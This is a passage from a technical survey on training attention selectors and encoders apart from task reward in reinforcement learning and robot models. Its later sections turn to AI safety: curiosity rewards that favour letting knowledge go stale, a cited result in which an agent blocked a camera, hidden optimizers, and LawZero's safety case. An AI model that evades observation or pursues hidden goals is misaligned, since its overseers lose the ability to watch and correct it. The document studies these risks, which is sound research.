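Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the prediction from the first frame scores 2 against its true successor and 1 and 0 against the other two. The true successor's share is 0.665, so the loss is 0.41. Including the wrong successors discourages collapse, because if the encoder produced the same output for every image, each share would be one third and the loss would rise to 1.10.

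Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts on the encoder's output and stores the frames it sees, without their rewards.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, and a stop-gradient keeps this update out of the encoder.
3. The ATC loss updates the encoder on stored frames.
4. The slow copy moves 1% of the way towards the current encoder.

On six simulated movement tasks, with ten training runs each, the decoupled agents scored about the same as end-to-end agents or higher, although the cheetah task needed twice as many encoder updates as the others. When the agent had to swing up a pole and earned reward only once the pole was vertical, the decoupled version learned significantly faster.

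Sparse reward also explains the clearest gain, which came in a game of laser tag set in a 3D maze. An untrained agent often sees opponents but rarely tags one. The agent trained on reward alone stayed at an average score of zero, while the ATC encoder learned to represent opponents before the agent could score.

A second maze task, in which the agent had to find a goal object it rarely saw, is weaker evidence for decoupling. With frames drawn evenly from memory, ATC did slightly worse than end-to-end training. It did better after Stooke and colleagues drew frames with probability proportional to 1 + R_abs, where R_abs is the discounted sum of the absolute rewards that follow. This lets reward influence the encoder through its training data. Because the formula uses absolute values, the reversed-reward test would not detect this influence.

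The decoupled encoder matched end-to-end training in five of eight Atari games but did notably worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. Adding the ATC loss to ordinary reward training improved performance in both games, so the encoder learned something useful from the objective, but not everything those games required.

Another Breakout experiment shows how a fixed objective can lead an encoder to focus on the wrong detail. Stooke and colleagues pretrained several encoders on recorded games, froze them and mapped which parts of the screen activated them most. A poorly performing encoder responded mainly to the paddle, which is enough to tell many frames apart. A better one responded to the area near the ball, as did an encoder trained on reward. They trained the better encoder with random shifts and on sequences of neighboring frames, so it had to distinguish nearly identical moments.

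The improvement did not require reward in the loss, but the researchers identified it by comparing game scores, which is a form of outer-loop selection. The encoder's own loss would not have been a reliable guide, since most of the pretrained encoders picked the right frame well over 90% of the time and Stooke and colleagues saw no strong link between that accuracy and the agent's performance.

Frozen encoders transferred well between similar tasks. Agents using one encoder, pretrained on four movement tasks with only 20,000 updates, did at least as well on four other tasks as agents trained end to end. An encoder trained on eight Atari games at once did worse in three of them than encoders trained on one game each. Widening the network recovered part of the lost performance, so limited capacity was one cause. In all these tests, the encoders were trained on recordings of agents that had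 already learned from reward.

### Barriers in robot models

Recent results on robots are less favorable. Driess and colleagues use the method described earlier, which they call knowledge insulation. A stop-gradient keeps the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone (the large vision-language model). The backbone learns instead from action tokens, a coarser version of the movements the action expert produces.

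*VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's own account of that research, reports that the insulated model scored higher than a version with action tokens but no barrier. The advantage is uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed would arise about 8% of the time for shirt folding (p = 0.083) and 4.9% of the time for putting items in a drawer. The insulated model also needed 7.5 times fewer training steps than the company's earlier model, π0. This is probably mostly due to the action tokens, because a model trained only on such tokens learned just as quickly.

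The action tokens come from the recorded movements that the task network has to reproduce, so they are a form of task reward. To separate the tokens' effect from the barrier's, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, trained models with and without each. They tested driving models on 827 simulated scenes and measured how far the car got along its route.

| Driving, average route progress | With barrier | Without barrier |
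|---|---|---|
| Action tokens | 0.600 | 0.703 |
| No action tokens | 0.425 | 0.601 |

The barrier lowered progress in both rows, and by more when the backbone had no action tokens to learn from. Either source of task information alone brought progress to about 0.60, and progress was highest with both. Even with the barrier and no action tokens, the backbone learned something about the task, because every backbone also trained on written explanations of how the car should respond to traffic, so a fully decoupled backbone might do even worse.

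A simpler test, in which the models only had to predict a recorded car's path, would have missed some of the performance lost to the barrier. In that test, the barrier made little difference as long as the backbone had action tokens. Without the tokens, removing the barrier cut the prediction error by about 25%. Small errors may matter more when the car actually drives, because each one changes what the car sees next.

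The order of training mattered too. Hancock and colleagues also trained the backbone alone for 100,000 steps before adding the action expert. Without action tokens, the barrier then reduced route progress by only 0.032, compared with 0.176 in the results above, where the backbone and expert started training together. This suggests that pretraining can prevent much of this drop, although the schedules gave the backbone and expert different numbers of updates.

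On three simulated household tasks, the barrier again lowered performance. The figures give the average share of each task that the robot completed.

| Robot model | Action tokens | With barrier | Without barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation of π0.5 | Yes | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| Reimplementation of π0.5 | No | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | Yes | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | No | 14.5% | 36.5% |

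Each figure comes from one training run, so the smallest gap could be chance. The large gaps without action tokens appear in both models.

These results seem to conflict with those of Driess and colleagues, but the experiments differed. Driess and colleagues used real robots and found the barrier most useful for following spoken-style instructions in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence reports that the barrier helps most when the backbone isn't also trained on general images and text from the web, which protect its existing knowledge. Every model in the newer study was trained on such data, so the barrier had less knowledge left to protect.

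Route progress also does not measure safety. Among the driving models that used action tokens and whose two parts did not start training together, those without the barrier caused more collisions, even though they made similar or greater progress.

### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Freezing a vision encoder is a stricter separation than a stop-gradient, because no loss can adapt it to the robot. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of freezing on a small robot policy that used DINOv2, an encoder pretrained without labels. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 97.0% of the time when the encoder was trained on the tasks and 77.2% of the time when it was frozen.

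The frozen encoder did no better than the 78.1% reached by an encoder trained from scratch on the tasks alone. To find out what the frozen features lacked, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the robot's movements from them. It explained 24% of the variation in the movements, compared with 81% for the adapted features. The frozen encoder had helped identify objects and scenes in its original training, but fine control needed details that were hard to extract from its features.

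*VLM4VLA* (2026) reports even larger losses with encoders from vision-language models, which learned from images paired with text. The table shows success rates in 96 trials on SimplerEnv, a simulation of real robot tasks.

| Model | Vision encoder trained | Vision encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| Paligemma-1 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

The number of trainable parameters does not explain the drop. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the smaller model had in total, but it performed much worse than the smaller model did with all its parameters trained. Freezing the word embeddings, which represent the instruction's words as lists of numbers, made little difference. *VLM4VLA* suggests that the drop occurs because the visual features suit answering questions better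 than controlling a robot arm, and because the encoders had seen few simulated scenes.

*MAPS* (2025) reports the opposite, that freezing the vision encoder generally improved performance. Freezing DINOv2 gave about 5% better results in unfamiliar conditions than freezing SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. Freezing the language part of the model led to almost no success on SimplerEnv. *MAPS* argues that freezing the vision encoder preserves general knowledge of shape and depth that training on a narrow set of robot data would erode.

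Freezing DINOv2 may have hurt Chen and colleagues' policy because the policy was too small to reprocess the frozen features. That would not explain the large losses in *VLM4VLA*, whose language models remained trainable. The studies differ in their models, training data and tests, and none isolates the cause of the losses.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on whether the rest of the system has learned to work with fixed features. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026) compared two families of robot model. In the π models, the backbone and the action expert had adapted to each other during pretraining, and freezing the backbone afterwards slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. In GR00T, the backbone had been largely frozen from the start, and freezing it again made almost no difference. By analogy, developers who want a frozen selector should probably freeze it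 before training the task network, as in the three-step procedure for gaze policies.

Developers can also roughly judge the quality of the frozen part in advance. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) scored 14 frozen encoders on robot recordings without training a policy on them. Encoders with higher scores tended to give higher success rates on 21 simulated tasks when the policy relied directly on their features. Such a score could help developers avoid an unsuitable encoder without comparing task results, although the recorded robot movements contain some information about the tasks.

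Some developers accept lower accuracy to save training time and memory. *When to Switch* (2026) reports an average success rate of 33.0% on a set of simulated tasks with the backbone frozen, and 38.9% with the backbone trained too. Training everything took 96 hours instead of 36, and 40 gigabytes of memory per processor instead of 18. The largest gains came on tests of complex instructions and unfamiliar textures. In *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025), training only the action part slightly improved the robot's recognition of objects, but the robot learned the movements poorly even in familiar situations.

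### Selecting for the instruction

Chen and colleagues also tested how much their robot gained from choosing what to pass on, which is closer to testing a selector than the encoder comparisons are. Each camera image produces 256 sets of features, one per patch. A component called a resampler condenses them into 48 using soft attention, and the instruction influences which patches get the most weight. The resampler learns from the robot's success at imitating demonstrations.

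Success on LIBERO was 97.0% with the resampler, but fell to 83.2% when the researchers removed it and passed on all 256 sets of features. Passing on more of the input narrows the gap between a good selector and a bad one, but it can also make the task harder for the task network.

Most of the improvement came from tasks in which the scene is the same and only the instruction determines what to do. Success on these tasks rose from 55.8% to 95.8%. The resampler had learned to select different details for different instructions. Changing the instruction but not the image altered its output by 49.7%, compared with 5.4% for the features when the robot received all of them.

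Chen and colleagues then added a penalty that compressed every set of features in the same way, whatever the instruction. Success on the instruction-dependent tasks fell from 95.8% to 33.0%, and changing the instruction now altered the output by only 13.6%. Forcing a model to discard information without regard to the robot's task can therefore harm performance, but this experiment did not test decoupling, because the resampler was still learning from the task.

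A selector trained on reconstruction or surprise faces a similar problem. "Pick up the cup" and "close the drawer" require different glimpses of the same room, but the fixed objective gives the selector the same reward for a glimpse in both cases. Adding the instruction as an input would not help by itself, because the training would not reward the selector for using it. The selector therefore needs more glimpses to cover both the cup and the drawer, or it will sometimes miss the object named in the instruction.

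### The comparisons side by side

The last column compares each decoupled system with one whose selector or encoder also learned from the task, except in the row for long texts.

| Setting | Barrier | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Selectors** | | |
| Atari masks, Wu and colleagues | Pretrained on random play, then fixed | Slight loss |
| PhysEnv gaze, Sahni and Isbell | Pretrained on surprise, then frozen | Gain in task reward |
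| Look-around gaze, Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Trained separately on scene completion | Gain of 0.7 points on scenes, loss of 3.0 on light sources |
| 128K-token texts, *GLM-5* | Indexer trained by imitation | Loss of 0.35 points against full attention |
| **Encoders and backbones** | | |
| Movement tasks, Srinivas and colleagues | Stop-gradient before the convolutional layers | Little or no loss on most tasks, clear loss on cheetah |
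| Movement tasks, Stooke and colleagues | Stop-gradient | Equal or better on all six |
| Atari games, Stooke and colleagues | Stop-gradient | Equal in five of eight, clear losses in Breakout and Space Invaders |
| Driving with action tokens, Hancock and colleagues | Stop-gradient | Loss of 0.103 in route progress |
| Driving without action tokens, Hancock and colleagues | Stop-gradient | Loss of 0.176 in route progress |
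| LIBERO, Chen and colleagues | Frozen encoder | Loss of 19.8 points |
| SimplerEnv, *VLM4VLA* | Frozen encoder | Loss of 21 to 42 points |
| Simulated robot tasks, *When to Switch* | Frozen backbone | Loss of 5.9 points |

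## Can a selector that never sees task reward still plan?

A selector that never sees task reward can still plan if it learns by reinforcement learning from a reward that counts later glimpses. Even when that reward measures only surprise, the selector can get more of it by considering how its current choice affects later glimpses. A selector that learns from a separate target at each step has no such incentive, but researchers disagree about whether the lack of incentive rules out planning.

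### Planning to be surprised

The indexers in language models learn from a separate target for each token, while a selector trained by reinforcement learning usually learns from the sum of the rewards that follow each choice. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward one step later is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps later by γ².

Suppose the robot has two glimpses left and earns reward for finding errors in its memory of the room. A person is walking near the door, and a towel on a hook is swinging to a stop. The memory's error at the door is 1.0 now. If the window is elsewhere, that error grows to 2.0 by the next glimpse because the person keeps moving. The error at the towel is 0.4 now and falls to 0.1 by the next glimpse as the towel settles.

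| First glimpse | Reward now | Reward from the next glimpse | Total with γ = 0 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Towel | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Without any task reward, the selector's best choice depends on how much weight it gives the future. With no weight (γ = 0), it does best by looking at the door. With γ = 0.9, it does best by looking at the towel first and letting its information about the person go out of date, because correcting it later earns more under its self-supervised objective. The switch happens once γ exceeds about 0.32. Until the correction, the arm works from a memory that is wrong by 1.0 at the door.

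A per-step target gives a different result. If the target divides attention in proportion to the current errors, the door gets 0.71 and the towel 0.29. For a selector that gives each place 0.5, the gradient on the door's score is 0.5 − 0.71 = −0.21, so training raises that score. The calculation doesn't include the 2.0 that the door would yield later.

A selector could choose the towel without planning, because REINFORCE could teach it a habit of looking at swinging objects before people, which requires no prediction. But such a habit fails in rooms where the errors grow differently, so the reward favors a selector that can predict how they will grow.

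Credit for later results creates the incentive to plan, and reinforcement learning is only one way to provide that credit. Sahni and Isbell train their memory by backpropagation on errors summed over a whole episode, so an error can adjust how the memory recorded an observation many steps earlier. A soft selector trained through the same chain would also get credit for later errors. Conversely, reinforcement learning with γ = 0 gives each glimpse credit only for its own reward.

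Their mathematical argument for the surprise reward also applies only one step ahead, to the memory's picture of the next moment. A discounted sum of surprises is a different objective, because it can reward a selector for letting errors build up.

Something like this build-up occurred in their gridworld. While the window was following the agent, the memory partly forgot the walls and the goal, and its errors on them rose. The window later returned to both for a short time. Forgetting made familiar objects rewarding again, though nothing suggests that the selector caused the forgetting to gain that reward.

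### The noisy television

A selector rewarded for surprise can also get stuck even if it doesn't plan. If a television in the room shows random static, the memory can never learn to predict the next frame. Its error stays high, so the window keeps getting rewarded for staying on the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

The problem affects one of the oldest formulas for artificial curiosity, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward an agent in proportion to its prediction error. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent with this reward does no better near a noisy television than one that acts at random. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) adds that the agent remains drawn to the television even after it has learned everything else. Sahni and Isbell acknowledge this weakness in their own method and leave it to future work.

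Setting the discount factor γ to 0 does not help, because the static produces a high prediction error immediately. If the error is 3.0 at the television and 1.0 at the door, a selector that maximizes only immediate error will attend to the television and miss the person at the door.

A second formula from 1991 rewards learning instead. The selector's reward is the decrease in prediction error over one training step. Training on static leaves the error at 3.0, so the reward is 0. If training on the person's walk lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.7, the reward is 0.3 and the window turns to the door.

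*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) turns this idea into a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, citing evidence that people also track their own progress when they explore. But progress is hard to define. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* treats it as an abstract target, with prediction error and its change over time as only proxies.

A related approach compares each error with the error expected in that situation. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, tested it on a simulated robot arm watched by a fixed camera. The robot had no task and earned reward when the camera image was hard to reconstruct and when the result of a movement was hard to predict. Rewarding the raw prediction error encouraged large, jerky movements, because these are hard to predict whether or not the robot learns anything from them.

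They therefore trained another network to estimate the usual error b for the current view, movement and recent history. If e is the actual error, the adjusted reward is, apart from a small constant for numerical stability,

max(0, log e − log b)

A prediction error of 3.0 gives no reward where 3.0 is normal, while an error of 1.0 gives a reward of 0.92 where 0.4 is normal. After 10 million steps, the robot's vision model reconstructed new images with 14.5% less error than one trained with the image reward alone. Adding the raw prediction error instead reduced reconstruction error by 6.8%. Zarifis and colleagues did not include a noisy television, so the result directly supports the formula only as a way to prevent exaggerated movement.

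The adjustment might also reduce the reward for letting knowledge go stale. If the estimated error accounted for how long the door had been out of view, it would be 2.0 there, and the selector would get no reward for finding an error of that size.

Neither changing the discount nor rewarding learning solves both problems:

| Reward | Drawn to static? | Incentive to plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, γ = 0 | Yes | No |
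| Prediction error, γ = 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Learning progress, γ = 0 | Much less | No |
| Learning progress, γ = 0.9 | Much less | Yes |

In the last row, the selector could score higher on its objective by ordering glimpses to make later learning faster. It could even benefit from letting the model forget something and then relearn it.

The third row looks safest, and it fits the *MONA* result, in which the agent blocked the camera only when training credited its actions with much later rewards. However, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among many short-sighted learners can bring back behavior that pays off only later. Ignoring the future also removes the selector's incentive to make a glimpse whose main value is to guide the next one.

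### Does no incentive mean no planning?

Suppose developers remove every reward for later effects. AI safety researchers still disagree about whether the trained network could plan.

The optimistic case starts from whether the answer already exists when the network makes its guess. A network that fills in a hidden word from an old book cannot change that word, so training cannot reward it for making its guess come true. A network that forecasts next month's sales and later learns from the result could be rewarded this way, because its forecast may affect the sales. A mask trained on recorded video resembles the network filling in the word, while a gaze policy that trains as the robot works is closer to the sales forecaster, because its glimpses influence what the arm does and what the camera sees next.

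People can give a harmless predictor influence over what it predicts by acting on its predictions. For example, traders might secretly watch a network's predictions of share prices and buy whenever it expects a fall. Their buying tends to raise the price, so the network learns from its errors to stop predicting falls. Its forecasts become self-fulfilling, although nobody rewarded it for influencing the market.

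The optimistic case also relies on the fact that backpropagation computes gradients only through the operations written into the training program. If a network happened to corrupt the computer's memory in a way that lowered its recorded loss, the gradient would not include that effect, so training would not systematically preserve or improve the trick. Trial-and-error methods reinforce whatever was followed by a better score, however it came about. A gaze policy trained by REINFORCE therefore lacks this protection even when its reward is self-supervised.

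The network may still contain a search process. For example, it might try several interpretations of a sentence and keep the best one. The optimists consider this harmless as long as the search chooses among guesses rather than among ways to affect the world.

The main objection is that training can produce traits it does not reward. Many networks give the right answers on the same data, and training may tend to find the simple ones. If one of the simplest pursues a goal, training could find it even though pursuing the goal never lowered the loss. Such a network might act on its goal once it is in use.

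The optimists reply that a preference for simple networks favors those with goals mainly when the task requires planning in the world. A robot that runs a factory has to deal with suppliers, replace missing materials and repair itself. Once a network can do all that, directing its abilities at one simple goal may be the simplest way to perform well. Filling in a hidden word doesn't require such planning, so a network that can't do it should be simpler and equally accurate.

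The disagreement is about whether planning requires an extra component or is a by-product of guessing well. A good guesser has to model the world and search among possible answers, and these abilities may be most of what a planner needs. The optimists doubt this but do not claim to be certain.

The answer may depend on the selector. DeepSeek's indexer scores each token with a few simple products, which leaves it little capacity to plan on its own. A gaze policy for a crowded room may have to predict where people will walk, so it would already have some of the abilities that planning requires. If it is also rewarded for discounted surprise, its objective requires foresight, and the optimists' reply no longer applies.

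### LawZero's safety case

Bengio and colleagues take up the same objection in their safety case for LawZero's planned predictor. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, though they do not rule it out.

The predictor would work behind a guardrail, separate code that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still raises the odds of that harm above a set limit, which can happen only if it underestimates the danger of its own answers.

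Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 50, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 20,000. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

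The inequality follows from averaging over the bands, so the case depends on the reasons to expect C and R to be small. It assumes that dangerous predictors are rare in every band and that training does not concentrate on them. Consequence invariance supports the second assumption by removing any signal that directly favors harmful results. The case also assumes that the training data and the predictor's starting beliefs are neutral, meaning nobody has arranged them to lead to harm.

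The argument that harmful predictors are rare is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose that harming each user requires the guardrail to wrongly approve a reply in 100 conversation turns, and that 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

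Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration and do not assume independence in their proof. Independence still matters a great deal, because if one flaw made a predictor underrate psychological harm in every conversation, all 10,000 errors would occur together, with the same probability as that flaw. They concede that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalizes.

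The safety case is weaker when applied to a selector. It covers harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistake, so it offers little reassurance about failures that one persistent bias can cause, such as never looking at the robot's warning lamp.

Consequence invariance also allows some steering. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down at each step, and the published forecasts influence its direction. Swapping up and down produces an equally probable future, so an invariant predictor cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides unless it would equally push it towards −5. But it can pull the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero in place. A gaze policy could similarly be biased towards the center of a symmetrical scene without violating invariance.

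The argument does not fully exclude a hidden optimizer, meaning a process inside the network that pursues its own goal while giving plausible explanations. Bengio and colleagues reason that it would either show up in those explanations or have to make coordinated errors, which the training loss penalizes. They propose testing their claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors from different starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

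LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organization's summary for general readers, presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

### The line between predictor and agent

Turning a predictor into an agent takes little work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper by Yoshua Bengio's team, explains that a user could do it by asking the system how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. The loop as a whole then pursues a goal, even though the predictor's training hasn't changed.

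Some critics think the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A comment on its online announcement gives the example of an AI that rates chess moves. The AI counts as a classifier if people just read its ratings, and as a chess player if a program plays the highest-rated move. Similarly, a selector's score for the door is only a number until a motor turns the camera toward it.

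The response also argues that a system that forms theories about the world may form theories about itself. If several theories fit the data equally well, a very capable system could have some freedom to choose among them, and people might be unable to monitor that choice.

Another participant accepts that there is a spectrum but thinks a dangerous agent becomes more likely as training depends more on outcomes, measures them over a longer time and ties the system more closely to the world. Training on a company's share price over several years would be near the riskier end, and training on the accuracy of each answer near the other.

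On such a spectrum, an indexer trained to imitate a frozen model would be close to the safe end, followed by a gaze policy rewarded for immediate surprise, one rewarded for discounted surprise, and one trained on task reward over long episodes. The chess example is still a problem because this ranking considers only how developers trained the selector, not what the rest of the system does with its choices.

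### Planning by the whole system

A selector that does no planning can still be part of a system that plans what to see, because the task network can learn to steer the selector at run time.

Suppose a frozen selector always points the window at whatever moved last, and the arm can grasp only what the window shows. A cup stands outside the window. The arm nudges the table, earning no reward, and the cup rattles. The selector points the window at the cup, and two steps after the nudge the arm picks it up, earning one point. With γ = 0.9, that point is worth 0.81 at the time of the nudge, so reward training favors nudging the table over waiting, and the task network learns to use the selector's fixed rule.

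The robot that Zarifis and colleagues trained shows that a system can control its view without controlling its camera. The camera never moved, so it was as passive as a selector can be. When the scene contained objects, adding the adjusted reward for unpredictable results to the image reward led the robot to move them more than five centimeters 18% more often. The average largest displacement rose from 12.2 to 17.9 centimeters. The robot learned this from surprise rather than from a task, but a network trained on task reward could control its view in the same way.

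The closest direct comparison of selectors is Sahni and Isbell's test of surprise-trained and reward-trained gaze, which measured reconstruction error and task reward but not planning. To measure planning, researchers could adapt the method that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban network. They would train simple classifiers to predict, from a selector's internal activity, where the window will be several glimpses later, then alter that activity and check whether the window's path changes to match. They would also need to test the task network this way, because it could contain a plan to steer the window even if the selector doesn't.
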